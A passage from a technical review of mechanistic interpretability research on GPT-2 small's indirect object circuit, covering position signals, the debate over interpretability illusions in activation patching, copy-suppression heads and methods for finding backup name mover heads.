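Inverting the position signal lowers the score by 4.4 to 4.9 logits, more than the 1.8 to 2.2 from inverting the token signal. When the two signals conflict, the model's output follows the position signal. The model still favors "Mary" when only the token signal is inverted (a score of 1.77), but it switches to "John" when only the position signal is inverted (−0.99).

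The formula is a good summary, with an average error that Wang and colleagues put at 7% of the normal logit difference. But its predictions are too low in all six conditions, by an average of 0.28 logits. Adding 0.28 to each prediction would reduce the average error to 0.10. One likely reason the predictions are low is that the patch replaces only four heads, and the rest of the model still processes a prompt whose answer is "Mary". The remaining errors suggest that the effects of the two signals don't simply add together. With the original position signal, going from "John" to an unrelated name lowers the logit difference by 1.10, and going on to "Mary" lowers it by another 0.68. With the position signal inverted, the same steps lower it by 0.97 and 1.20.

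The coefficients describe the model's final preference, not only the name movers' attention, because the patch can also affect the backup and negative heads. Wang and colleagues also checked attention and found that the two signals were enough to explain the name movers' average preference for the indirect object over S1.

They then looked for the source of the position signal. When they patched the duplicate token and induction heads with output from prompts where the position was different, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Using prompts with different names in the same positions gave less than 8% of that drop. These early heads therefore supply the position and hardly any of the name. The S-inhibition heads may get the name directly from S2, since the residual stream there starts out as the embedding of "John".

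### What the position signal measures

The position signal doesn't seem to depend on absolute position, such as "token 4". Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' output from prompts with a longer prefix but the same distance between S1 and S2, and the logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before patching. They expected the signal to depend mostly on the distance from S1 to S2. But the test kept that distance, the order of the names and the words between them fixed, so the result doesn't establish which of these the model uses.

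Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer by training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers and zeroing the layer 5 features one at a time. The three features that notably affected the logit difference all seemed to respond to a repeated token that had earlier stood just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal is the side of "and" on which the repeated name first appeared.

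They tested this without the autoencoders, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered prompts. In one set of prompts, they changed the names and added text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the same outputs gives 0%. In the other set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

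The 93% result makes distance an unlikely explanation, because the added text changed the distance. The 43% result shows that the word "and" matters, though a good part of the signal remains without it. "Alongside" may partly substitute for "and", or the model may also track the order of the names in some other way.

The induction heads could explain how this works. In all of Wang and colleagues' templates, the token after S1 is "and" if the subject comes first and a verb such as "went" if the subject comes second. A head that copies information about that token to S2 would therefore also convey the order of the names. If so, the signal could be weaker in sentences that introduce two people without "and". The selection can also fail when a prompt repeats both names, because repetition then no longer distinguishes the subject.

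### Finding the signal in the weights

If the signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second, a single direction in the residual stream could carry it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such directions in the weights. They started from the composition score, which measures how much of what one matrix writes another matrix reads:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

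Here $W_1$ is the OV matrix of an S-inhibition head, $W_2$ is the QK matrix of a mover head, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score was mostly noise for whole heads, as heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

Singular value decomposition gave a much clearer result. It splits each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 pieces that each write along one direction. One piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with mover head 9.9, and the other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant pieces. Deleting the top piece from a single head reduced 9.9's preference for the indirect object over S1 by 7 to 14%, except for head 7.3, where it had little effect. The reductions are modest, but each comes from removing one of 64 pieces in one of four heads.

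Merullo and colleagues then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one such direction. Decreasing the multiple reduced head 9.9's attention to the name in one position, and increasing it reduced the head's attention to the name in the other. Because the direction came from the weights, the inserted vector contained no information about the names in the prompt. This is more direct evidence for a position signal than the six conditions above, where the replacement output came from real prompts and could carry other information.

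The signal can also select from more than two options. In a task called Laundry List, the prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Varying one direction moved head 9.9's attention mainly between the first and last objects. Varying three directions, from heads 7.9 and 8.6, let the researchers move it to objects in between. Setting these directions according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, roughly what the unmodified model gets with four. With around ten objects or more, the range of settings that selected each object began to fragment, and the method worked less well. The researchers supplied the position of the answer themselves, so the gain shows that the mover head can follow such a signal, but GPT-2 small doesn't always produce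 the right one.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco, 2024) traces the same connection on individual prompts. It found that a few singular vectors of an attention head often account for the signals the head receives on this task, and used those vectors to follow redundant paths through GPT-2 small.

Cao and colleagues found that one of the components linking head 8.6 to the name movers suppresses certain names and also feeds the negative name movers. They also broke down head 9.6's attention from "to" to "Mary" into contributions from individual components. On the query side, the largest contributions came from components for prepositions and verbs connected to a person and for the context around a name. On the key side, they came from a component for names. Deleting these query-key pairs moved the attention away from "Mary". The descriptions of these components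 explain why 9.6 attends to a name, but the suppression from 8.6 is still needed to explain why it attends to Mary's.

### Whether a patched direction shows what the model uses

A direction that changes the answer when patched might not be one that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this problem for the position signal itself. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, one changes only the part of the activation that lies along it:

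$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Here $h_B$ is the activation on the prompt being run and $h_A$ is the activation on the other prompt.

Their toy network takes a number *x*, stores it as the hidden vector (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is always *x*. The first entry has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it weren't always 0. Patching the third entry from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the difference in the first entry to change the second entry, which is never active on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

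To see if this happens in GPT-2 small, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as desired. They trained one direction in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, both at END. Both locations are between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They patched activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names.

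The table gives two scores. The first is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes, so a value above 100% means that the average difference now favors the subject. The second is interchange accuracy, the share of prompts on which the patched model predicts the subject.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
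| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, keeping only the part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions can't affect anything later. Removing the trained MLP direction's component in those dimensions eliminates most of its effect, and replacing the whole hidden layer slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch creates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

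The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It keeps most of its effect when only the part that the name movers' queries read remains. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to it. This is good evidence that a single direction carries most of the position signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

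Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argue that real activations naturally vary along directions that have no effect, so a good direction can include some of them. In the toy network, the third entry is the obviously correct direction. When they removed its ineffective part and patched what was left, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would reject a correct explanation.

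That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the vector spans, which means scaling it back to length 1. The output is then exactly 5, so the correct direction passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make the loss worse. But the misleading direction also passes, because removing the ineffective part leaves both directions on the same line. So the toy network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

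Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 result. They consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure, and point out that the logit score can be large even when the behavior barely changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference. The warning is fair in general but doesn't apply here, because GPT-2 small starts with an average difference of about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of that size would reliably change the answer.

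Wu and colleagues add that such effects, if real, would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that the MLP contains two position signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. That result is hard to explain if the direction is something the MLP learned.

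Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, with an interchange accuracy of 70%, and hardly at all in the MLP. They report that it is spread across heads. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 lowered accuracy the most, which fits Wang and colleagues' circuit, but patching those two heads together gave less than 20%, and patching any single layer 8 head gave 0%. A single head may still contribute, because interchange accuracy counts only patches strong enough to change the answer.

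Merullo and colleagues tested their directions using the same two scores, partly to address the concern about illusions. Patching the directions removed 97.5% of the logit difference and gave an interchange accuracy of 35%. They had chosen the directions from the model's weights rather than training them to change the output, so such training couldn't have created the effect.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why that choice matters. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts and the model responds roughly linearly, the effects of patching each part separately sum to the effect of patching the full state. One part can then have a larger effect than the full state only if the rest of the state has an effect in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect favors such parts, and Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to change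 the logit difference as much as possible.

Both of those trained directions have a larger effect than the full state. In the MLP, the figures are 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the full state. In the residual stream, the direction removes 140.7% and the full state 123.6%, so by this reasoning about 17 percentage points of the direction's effect go beyond what the full state produces, even though Makelov and colleagues had validated this direction. The direction that most shifts the name movers' attention, which was not trained this way, removes 111.5%, less than the full state.

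Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether the excess is an illusion or hidden structure. Their comparison also can't detect every dormant pathway. In the toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole hidden vector, so the size of the effect doesn't show that the direction is misleading. A direction found by training therefore needs a separate check that earlier heads write to it and that the mover heads' queries read it.

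## Heads that lower the token they attend to

Wang and colleagues found two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10. On the indirect object task, these heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Suppose such a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", and its OV circuit lowers a name's logit by 5 for each unit of attention. The head then lowers the logit of "Mary" by 3.0 and that of "John" by 0.5, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls by 2.5.

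### Recognizing a negative mover head

The three checks for a name mover also work here, with some signs reversed. A negative mover on this task has a large negative direct effect, so an experimenter has to rank heads by the size of their effect, ignoring the sign. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Copy Suppression* that attribution methods designed to find only helpful components miss negative heads and so give an unfaithful account of the model.

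The second check is whether the head attends to the candidate names from the END position. As its attention to a name rises, its output along that name's unembedding vector should fall.

For the third check, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix and recomputed the copy score. The reversed score roughly measures how often a name is among the five tokens that the head would lower most if it attended only to that name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 scored 98%, while the average head scored 12%. That average is far above chance, so some other heads probably lower names too. Neither the reversed score nor the ordinary copy score shows how strongly a head writes or where it attends.

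The third check matters because an ordinary copying head can also have a negative direct effect. If it attends to "John", it raises the wrong name's logit and lowers the logit difference, as a negative mover does when it attends to "Mary".

### Hedging against confident errors

Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Suppose a model chooses between two names and is right nine times out of ten. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.47. If it gives 0.90 instead, the loss falls to 0.33. A head could make this change by lowering the logit difference between the two names by 2.4.

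Wang and colleagues offered this as speculation and didn't test it. Their figures suggest that hedging doesn't help on the indirect object task. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, which would justify odds of about 140 to 1, but its mean logit difference corresponds to odds of only 35 to 1. The comparison is rough because the difference varies between prompts. Still, the model's odds seem too low on this task, so any benefit from the negative heads probably comes from other text.

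### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues therefore studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of the text that GPT-2 was trained on. They found that its main role is what they call copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the context. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. That prediction is in the residual stream at the current position, where it shapes the head's query. The head attends to the earlier "love".
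3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support the last two steps. McDougall and colleagues calculated, for every token in the vocabulary, what head 10.7 would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. They then built a query from each token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the query matched the same token's key better than any other key.

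GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the second result could just mean that the head attends to repeated words. To check, McDougall and colleagues built the queries from the tokens' input representations instead. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to what the model is predicting.

On real text, the 5% of cases where head 10.7 affected the output most account for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of a sample of these cases, all three steps were visible: a token from the context was among the model's ten strongest predictions before the head, the head gave that token one of its two highest attention weights, and the token was among the ten that the head lowered most. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" continues with "passwords", but the earlier layers predicted a third "Adobe".

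To estimate how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its direct output except copy suppression. From each earlier position, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token there. They also kept output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They compared the result with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

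$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Each *D* is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the changed next-token probabilities are from the original ones. The result was 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with only the restriction on what the head writes, and 95.2% with only the restriction on which tokens it reads from, so most of the unexplained part comes from what the head writes.

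The 76.9% figure is easy to overread because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. The figure therefore works like a share of variance explained, and the remaining 23.1% corresponds to a typical logit error about half as large as the head's own effect (the square root of 0.231 is 0.48). The figure also covers only head 10.7, and McDougall and colleagues don't explain when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

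Copy suppression explains what 10.7 does on the indirect object task. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 raise "Mary" in layer 9, so by layer 10 the model is predicting a name from the context, and 10.7 attends to that name and lowers it. Head 10.0 can't affect 10.7 because they are in the same layer, but all three name movers can affect 11.10. McDougall and colleagues report that the name movers fully control the negative heads on this task, so disturbing the name movers changes how 10.7 behaves.

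The head looks harmful on this task because the right answer is always a copy. In ordinary text many copies are wrong, and head 10.7 lowers the model's loss overall. This partly supports the hedging guess, since the head reduces overconfidence in copied tokens. But the head doesn't need to detect that the model is uncertain. It responds to a predicted token that occurs in the context, whether or not that token is right. It is not known why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the whole reason.

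### A negative head that favors the right answer

GPT-2 medium also has a head that lowers the token it attends to, but this one helps with the task. Merullo and colleagues used similar prompts. In one, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, and Robert then gives someone a ring, so the right answer is "Matthew". Head 19.1 attends only to S2, the second "Robert", and lowers the logit of "Robert". When they measured each head's direct effect with path patching, 19.1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head, including the heads that copy "Matthew".

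S-inhibition heads also attend from END to S2, so the attention pattern alone can't distinguish them from a head like 19.1. S-inhibition heads change the mover heads' queries, while 19.1 lowers the wrong name directly. Head 12.3, one of the three S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium, does some of both, because it also lowers the names it attends to.

Copy suppression in its simplest form doesn't explain why 19.1 attends to S2. Several mover heads in layers 14 to 18 have already raised "Matthew" by the time 19.1 runs, so a head that worked like 10.7 should attend to "Matthew". Merullo and colleagues patched other heads' contributions to 19.1's query and found that it depends mainly on 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, which are mostly different from the heads that determine where the movers attend. They saw no obvious pattern in where 16.0 and 18.2 attend, so how 19.1 selects its target is still unclear.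 They suggest that a larger model may be able to control its positive and negative heads separately, whereas in GPT-2 small both kinds attend to the indirect object, but with only two models to compare, size is just one possible reason for the difference.

The same behavior occurs in Pythia. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, replaced each head's output with an average, one head at a time, and picked the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. In all three models that they studied closely, that head attended from END to S2 and wrote against the repeated name:

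| Model | Head | Attention to S2 | Output along the repeated name | Fall in logit difference when replaced | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 8.9 | 0.93 | −6.22 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | 12.12 | 0.34 | −2.10 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | 11.0 | 0.53 | −7.27 | 1.59 | 99% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the model scores the right name above the wrong one. In Pythia 160M, replacing one head reduces the logit difference by about 70% from its normal value of 3.79. This reduction is a total effect, so some of it may come from later heads that use the suppressing head's output, as they would use the output of an S-inhibition head.

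### What the sign of the OV circuit leaves open

Whether a head helps depends on which token it attends to and what its OV circuit does with that token. The table shows four invented heads on the Mary and John prompt. Each puts 0.6 of its attention on one name and 0.1 on the other, and raises or lowers a name's logit by 5 for each unit of attention on that name.

| Effect on the attended token | Main target | Change to "Mary" | Change to "John" | Change to the logit difference |
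|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Mary | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Raises it | John | +0.5 | +3.0 | −2.5 |
| Lowers it | Mary | −3.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Lowers it | John | −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 |

The first and last heads contribute equally to the logit difference, so that score doesn't distinguish a name mover from a head like 19.1, but the two logits viewed separately do. The last head also makes both names less likely relative to every other word, so it can improve the choice between the names while making the model less likely to output a name at all.

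"Negative mover head" should therefore describe only what a head does to the token it attends to. Whether the head helps the model is a separate matter that depends on the prompts. Head 10.7 makes the correct answer less likely on the indirect object task but lowers the loss on ordinary text. Whether a head helps also depends on which token it attends to. Merullo and colleagues improved GPT-2 medium's accuracy on a second task by forcing head 19.1 to attend to the wrong options.

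Lowering a token may also help a model handle negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studies prompts where adding a negation changes the right answer. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, restoring the part of head 31.13's output that comes from the answer tokens to its value without the negation made the original answer about 14% more likely. Restoring the full outputs of five such heads moved the model 21.4% of the way back toward its original preference, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads from the same layers. These tests show that the negation changes the heads' outputs, but the heads may be copying the original answer less strongly rather than actively lowering it.

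### How common opposing components are

Many components lower the logit of the token the model predicts, but most of them may have little in common with head 10.7. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the predicted token's logit into contributions from individual MLP units and attention channels, which are the separate dimensions of a head's output. Across 18 models, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total. At that ratio, a net total of 10 logits would be the sum of about +80 from some components and −70 from others.

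This ratio doesn't show how many heads are negative. If one channel of a head adds 5 logits and another subtracts 4, Oskin's method counts 4 logits of opposition, even though the head as a whole adds 1. The opposition was also spread thinly over a large share of the components.

Oskin looked for circuits dedicated to ruling out a particular token. He compared places in ordinary text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different continuations. In at least 95% of the pairs, the losing continuation still got a positive net contribution, and it lost because the predicted one got a larger contribution. The components that lowered the losing continuation were no stronger than those that lowered any other token. This result is consistent with copy suppression, since head 10.7 can suppress nearly any token in the vocabulary and isn't dedicated to one.

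Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found more structured opposition in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. They varied the signal in the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict and measured how 81 later components responded. Of the 68 with a reliable response, 52 opposed that signal. They argue that the intact model also has this opposition. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, they found the same kind of opposition in seven of the ten heads they could test. The count of 52 can't be used to estimate how common opposition is, because the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for true and false.

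In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) classified whole heads in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four labeled examples and label a fifth case. Among heads sensitive to the examples' labels, Wang counted 54 "writers", which support the right label, and 27 "cancellers", which work against it. These totals count a head twice if it qualified on both of the study's rule tasks. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. Replacing them with their average outputs, a milder ablation, changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points, so the benefit was less consistent.

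Opposing groups can also hide each other's effects. On one task in Pythia 410M, removing the writers lowered the score for the right label by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. An experimenter who tested only the combined group would wrongly conclude that these heads don't matter. The roles also varied by task. One group of heads worked against the right label on one of the rule tasks but supported the right answer when the model had to give antonyms.

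## Removing the mover heads and finding the backups

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 of GPT-2 small all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 of its usual 3.56. If these heads produced most of the model's preference for "Mary", removing them should have eliminated most of it.

They then removed the three name movers and ranked the heads again by path patching. Several heads that had made small positive contributions now made the largest ones. The negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one of them, 10.7, now pushed toward it.

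Some of the heads with a positive effect were S-inhibition heads, which were already part of the circuit. From the others, Wang and colleagues kept the eight with an effect above 2% and called them backup name movers. They describe this threshold as arbitrary and report that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. A lower threshold could have included more heads, so these eight aren't necessarily all the heads that compensate.

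### Eight heads that behave differently

The backups have little in common before the knockout. Wang and colleagues looked at where each one attends in the intact model and what it writes:

| Heads | Behavior in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend and write much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to the indirect object and S1, and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1 and mainly raises the subject's name |
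| 9.7 | Attends to S2 and writes against the name there |

The main text describes the last of these heads, 9.7, as copying S2, while the appendix describes it as writing negatively. The appendix is more plausible, because a head that raised the logit for "John" would lower the logit difference and shouldn't be on the list. If the appendix is right, 9.7 helps in the same way as head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, by lowering the logit for the wrong name.

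Head 11.2 is stranger because it favors the wrong name in the intact model but helps the right one after the knockout, so it must change what it attends to or writes. An experimenter who looked only at the intact model would have no reason to call it a backup. A head is called a "backup" because of how its effect changes when the main movers are removed, whether or not it copies names.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

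Backups also make it harder to tell whether a circuit is right. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for testing a circuit. Let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when the components in $X$ run normally and all other heads are mean-ablated. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C)\rvert$ is small |
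| Completeness | $\lvert F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit |
| Minimality | For every head $v$ in the circuit, there is some $K$ for which $\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ is large |

Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 3. A circuit that includes only the first is perfectly faithful. But removing that mechanism lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0 and leaves the model's at 3, so the circuit's incompleteness score is 3. A circuit that includes both is complete, but neither mechanism looks necessary in it because removing just one changes nothing. The minimality test therefore allows other heads to be removed first. Once the first mechanism is gone, removing the second lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

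The GPT-2 small circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is a measure of its faithfulness. The simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads is more faithful, losing 0.1 logits instead of 0.46. But it is less satisfactory on completeness, because the full model does much better than this circuit when whole classes of heads are removed from both.

Adding the backups fixes that failure, but the worst-case gap of 3.09 logits remains, and the simpler circuit does about as badly. Wang and colleagues found that gap with a greedy search, which at each step sampled ten heads from the circuit and removed the one that made the most difference. One set it found contained heads 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2. The search isn't exhaustive, so there may be worse sets.

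Every head passed the minimality test at a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference, though some passed narrowly. With other heads already removed, removing 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. Head 11.2 had the largest effect of any backup, lowering it from 1.37 to 0.95 when removed. The test uses the absolute change, so a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. With 9.9 and 10.0 already out of the circuit, removing 9.6 raised it from 1.91 to 2.11.

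### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the search for backups into a general procedure. The experimenter supplies a primary set, here the three name movers, and the method looks for heads that matter more once that set is gone:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Remove one candidate head, measure how far the logits move, and put it back. Repeat for every candidate.
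3. Remove the whole primary set and save the new logits.
4. Keep the primary set out, remove each candidate in turn, and measure how far the logits move from those in step 3.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the movement in step 2 from the size in step 4. Rank the candidates by the result.

In symbols, the score of a head $u$ with primary set $S$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

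where $z_0$ holds the intact model's logits and $z_A$ the logits with the heads in $A$ removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change *v* in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

This is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities $p_i$ that the intact model gives each token. Raising every logit equally gives a score of zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens barely affect it. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. The final score is the average over prompts.

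For example, suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5 and each head affects only the logit for "Mary". A change of *d* in that logit then has a size of 0.25*d*². The table shows five invented heads. A positive change means that removing the head lowers the logit, so the head was supporting "Mary".

| Head | Change, movers present | Size | Change, movers removed | Size | Growth |
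|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.16 | +0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposes less after the removal | −0.8 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Switches sides | −0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |

Subtracting each head's original effect from its effect after the removal puts the backup on top. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal would put the first head on top, although the removal didn't change its effect.

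The method finds heads whose effect gets larger, so it can miss other ways a model compensates, as the last two rows show. Squaring discards the sign, so a negative head whose effect weakens gets a negative score even though the weakening helps preserve the answer. A head that switches from opposing "Mary" to supporting it, as 10.7 did, can score zero.

The procedure takes little compute. GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads after excluding the three name movers, so the procedure needs 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run. This took about six seconds on one GPU, and the procedure took six minutes on Llama 3.1 8B.

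### How well the ranking recovers the known backups

Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight documented backups using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Ranking by growth scored 0.941. Pairing each of the eight backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs, and the backup ranked higher in about 1,000 of them.

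AtP\*, a gradient-based approximation to patching, was the best attribution score computed from the intact model. It reached 0.665 in the paper's detailed results, though the abstract gives 0.815. Gong and colleagues also prove that scores computed from the intact model can fail completely. In their constructed example, a backup head and an irrelevant head have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect until the primary set is removed.

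Real backups are easier to spot than that, and some simpler rankings did about as well as growth. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, so a ranking can score well just by putting late-layer heads first. The second column of the table therefore compares heads within those three layers only.

| What the ranking uses | All candidates | Layers 9 to 11 only |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect | 0.941 | 0.909 |
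| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| AtP\* in the intact model | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| How closely the head's output size tracks the name movers' | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention from END to the indirect object | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Change in direct logit attribution after the removal | 0.971 | 0.887 |

Attention to the indirect object can be measured without ablation, and it identifies backups better than growth does when heads from every layer are included. But much of that success comes from which layer a head is in, and growth does clearly better among the late heads. Using attention also requires knowing in advance what a backup should attend to.

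The last row is close to the method Wang and colleagues used to find the backups, so its high score is partly circular. Growth has some of the same advantage, since the labels depend on a name mover knockout. To check this, Gong and colleagues built a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the indirect object and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. They found five. Three were documented backups, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, may be backups that the original list missed. Growth scored 0.983 on this second list.

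The ranking is less useful for making a short list of heads to inspect than 0.941 suggests. Only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20 here, but a ratio can become unstable when a head's original effect is close to zero.

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these groups instead gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. So a disturbance of that size isn't enough on its own to make the backups respond.

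Omitting name movers from the primary set did much less harm than including unrelated heads. Supplying just one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered it to 0.74. If an experimenter is unsure about a head, leaving it out of the primary set is therefore safer.

### How much of the recovery comes from the backups

Gong and colleagues also measured each group's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after they removed the name movers. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.567 to 1.680. Head 10.6, for example, rose from 0.07 to 0.21. The row for other components below is the total minus the heads' contributions.

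| Source | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Other components | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups account for only about half of the recovery. The other half comes from heads outside the list, including the two negative name movers. These contributions are calculated with each run's own normalization, so a change in scale between runs may also affect them.

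To test whether the model relies on the backups' response, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' change in output helps preserve the answer.

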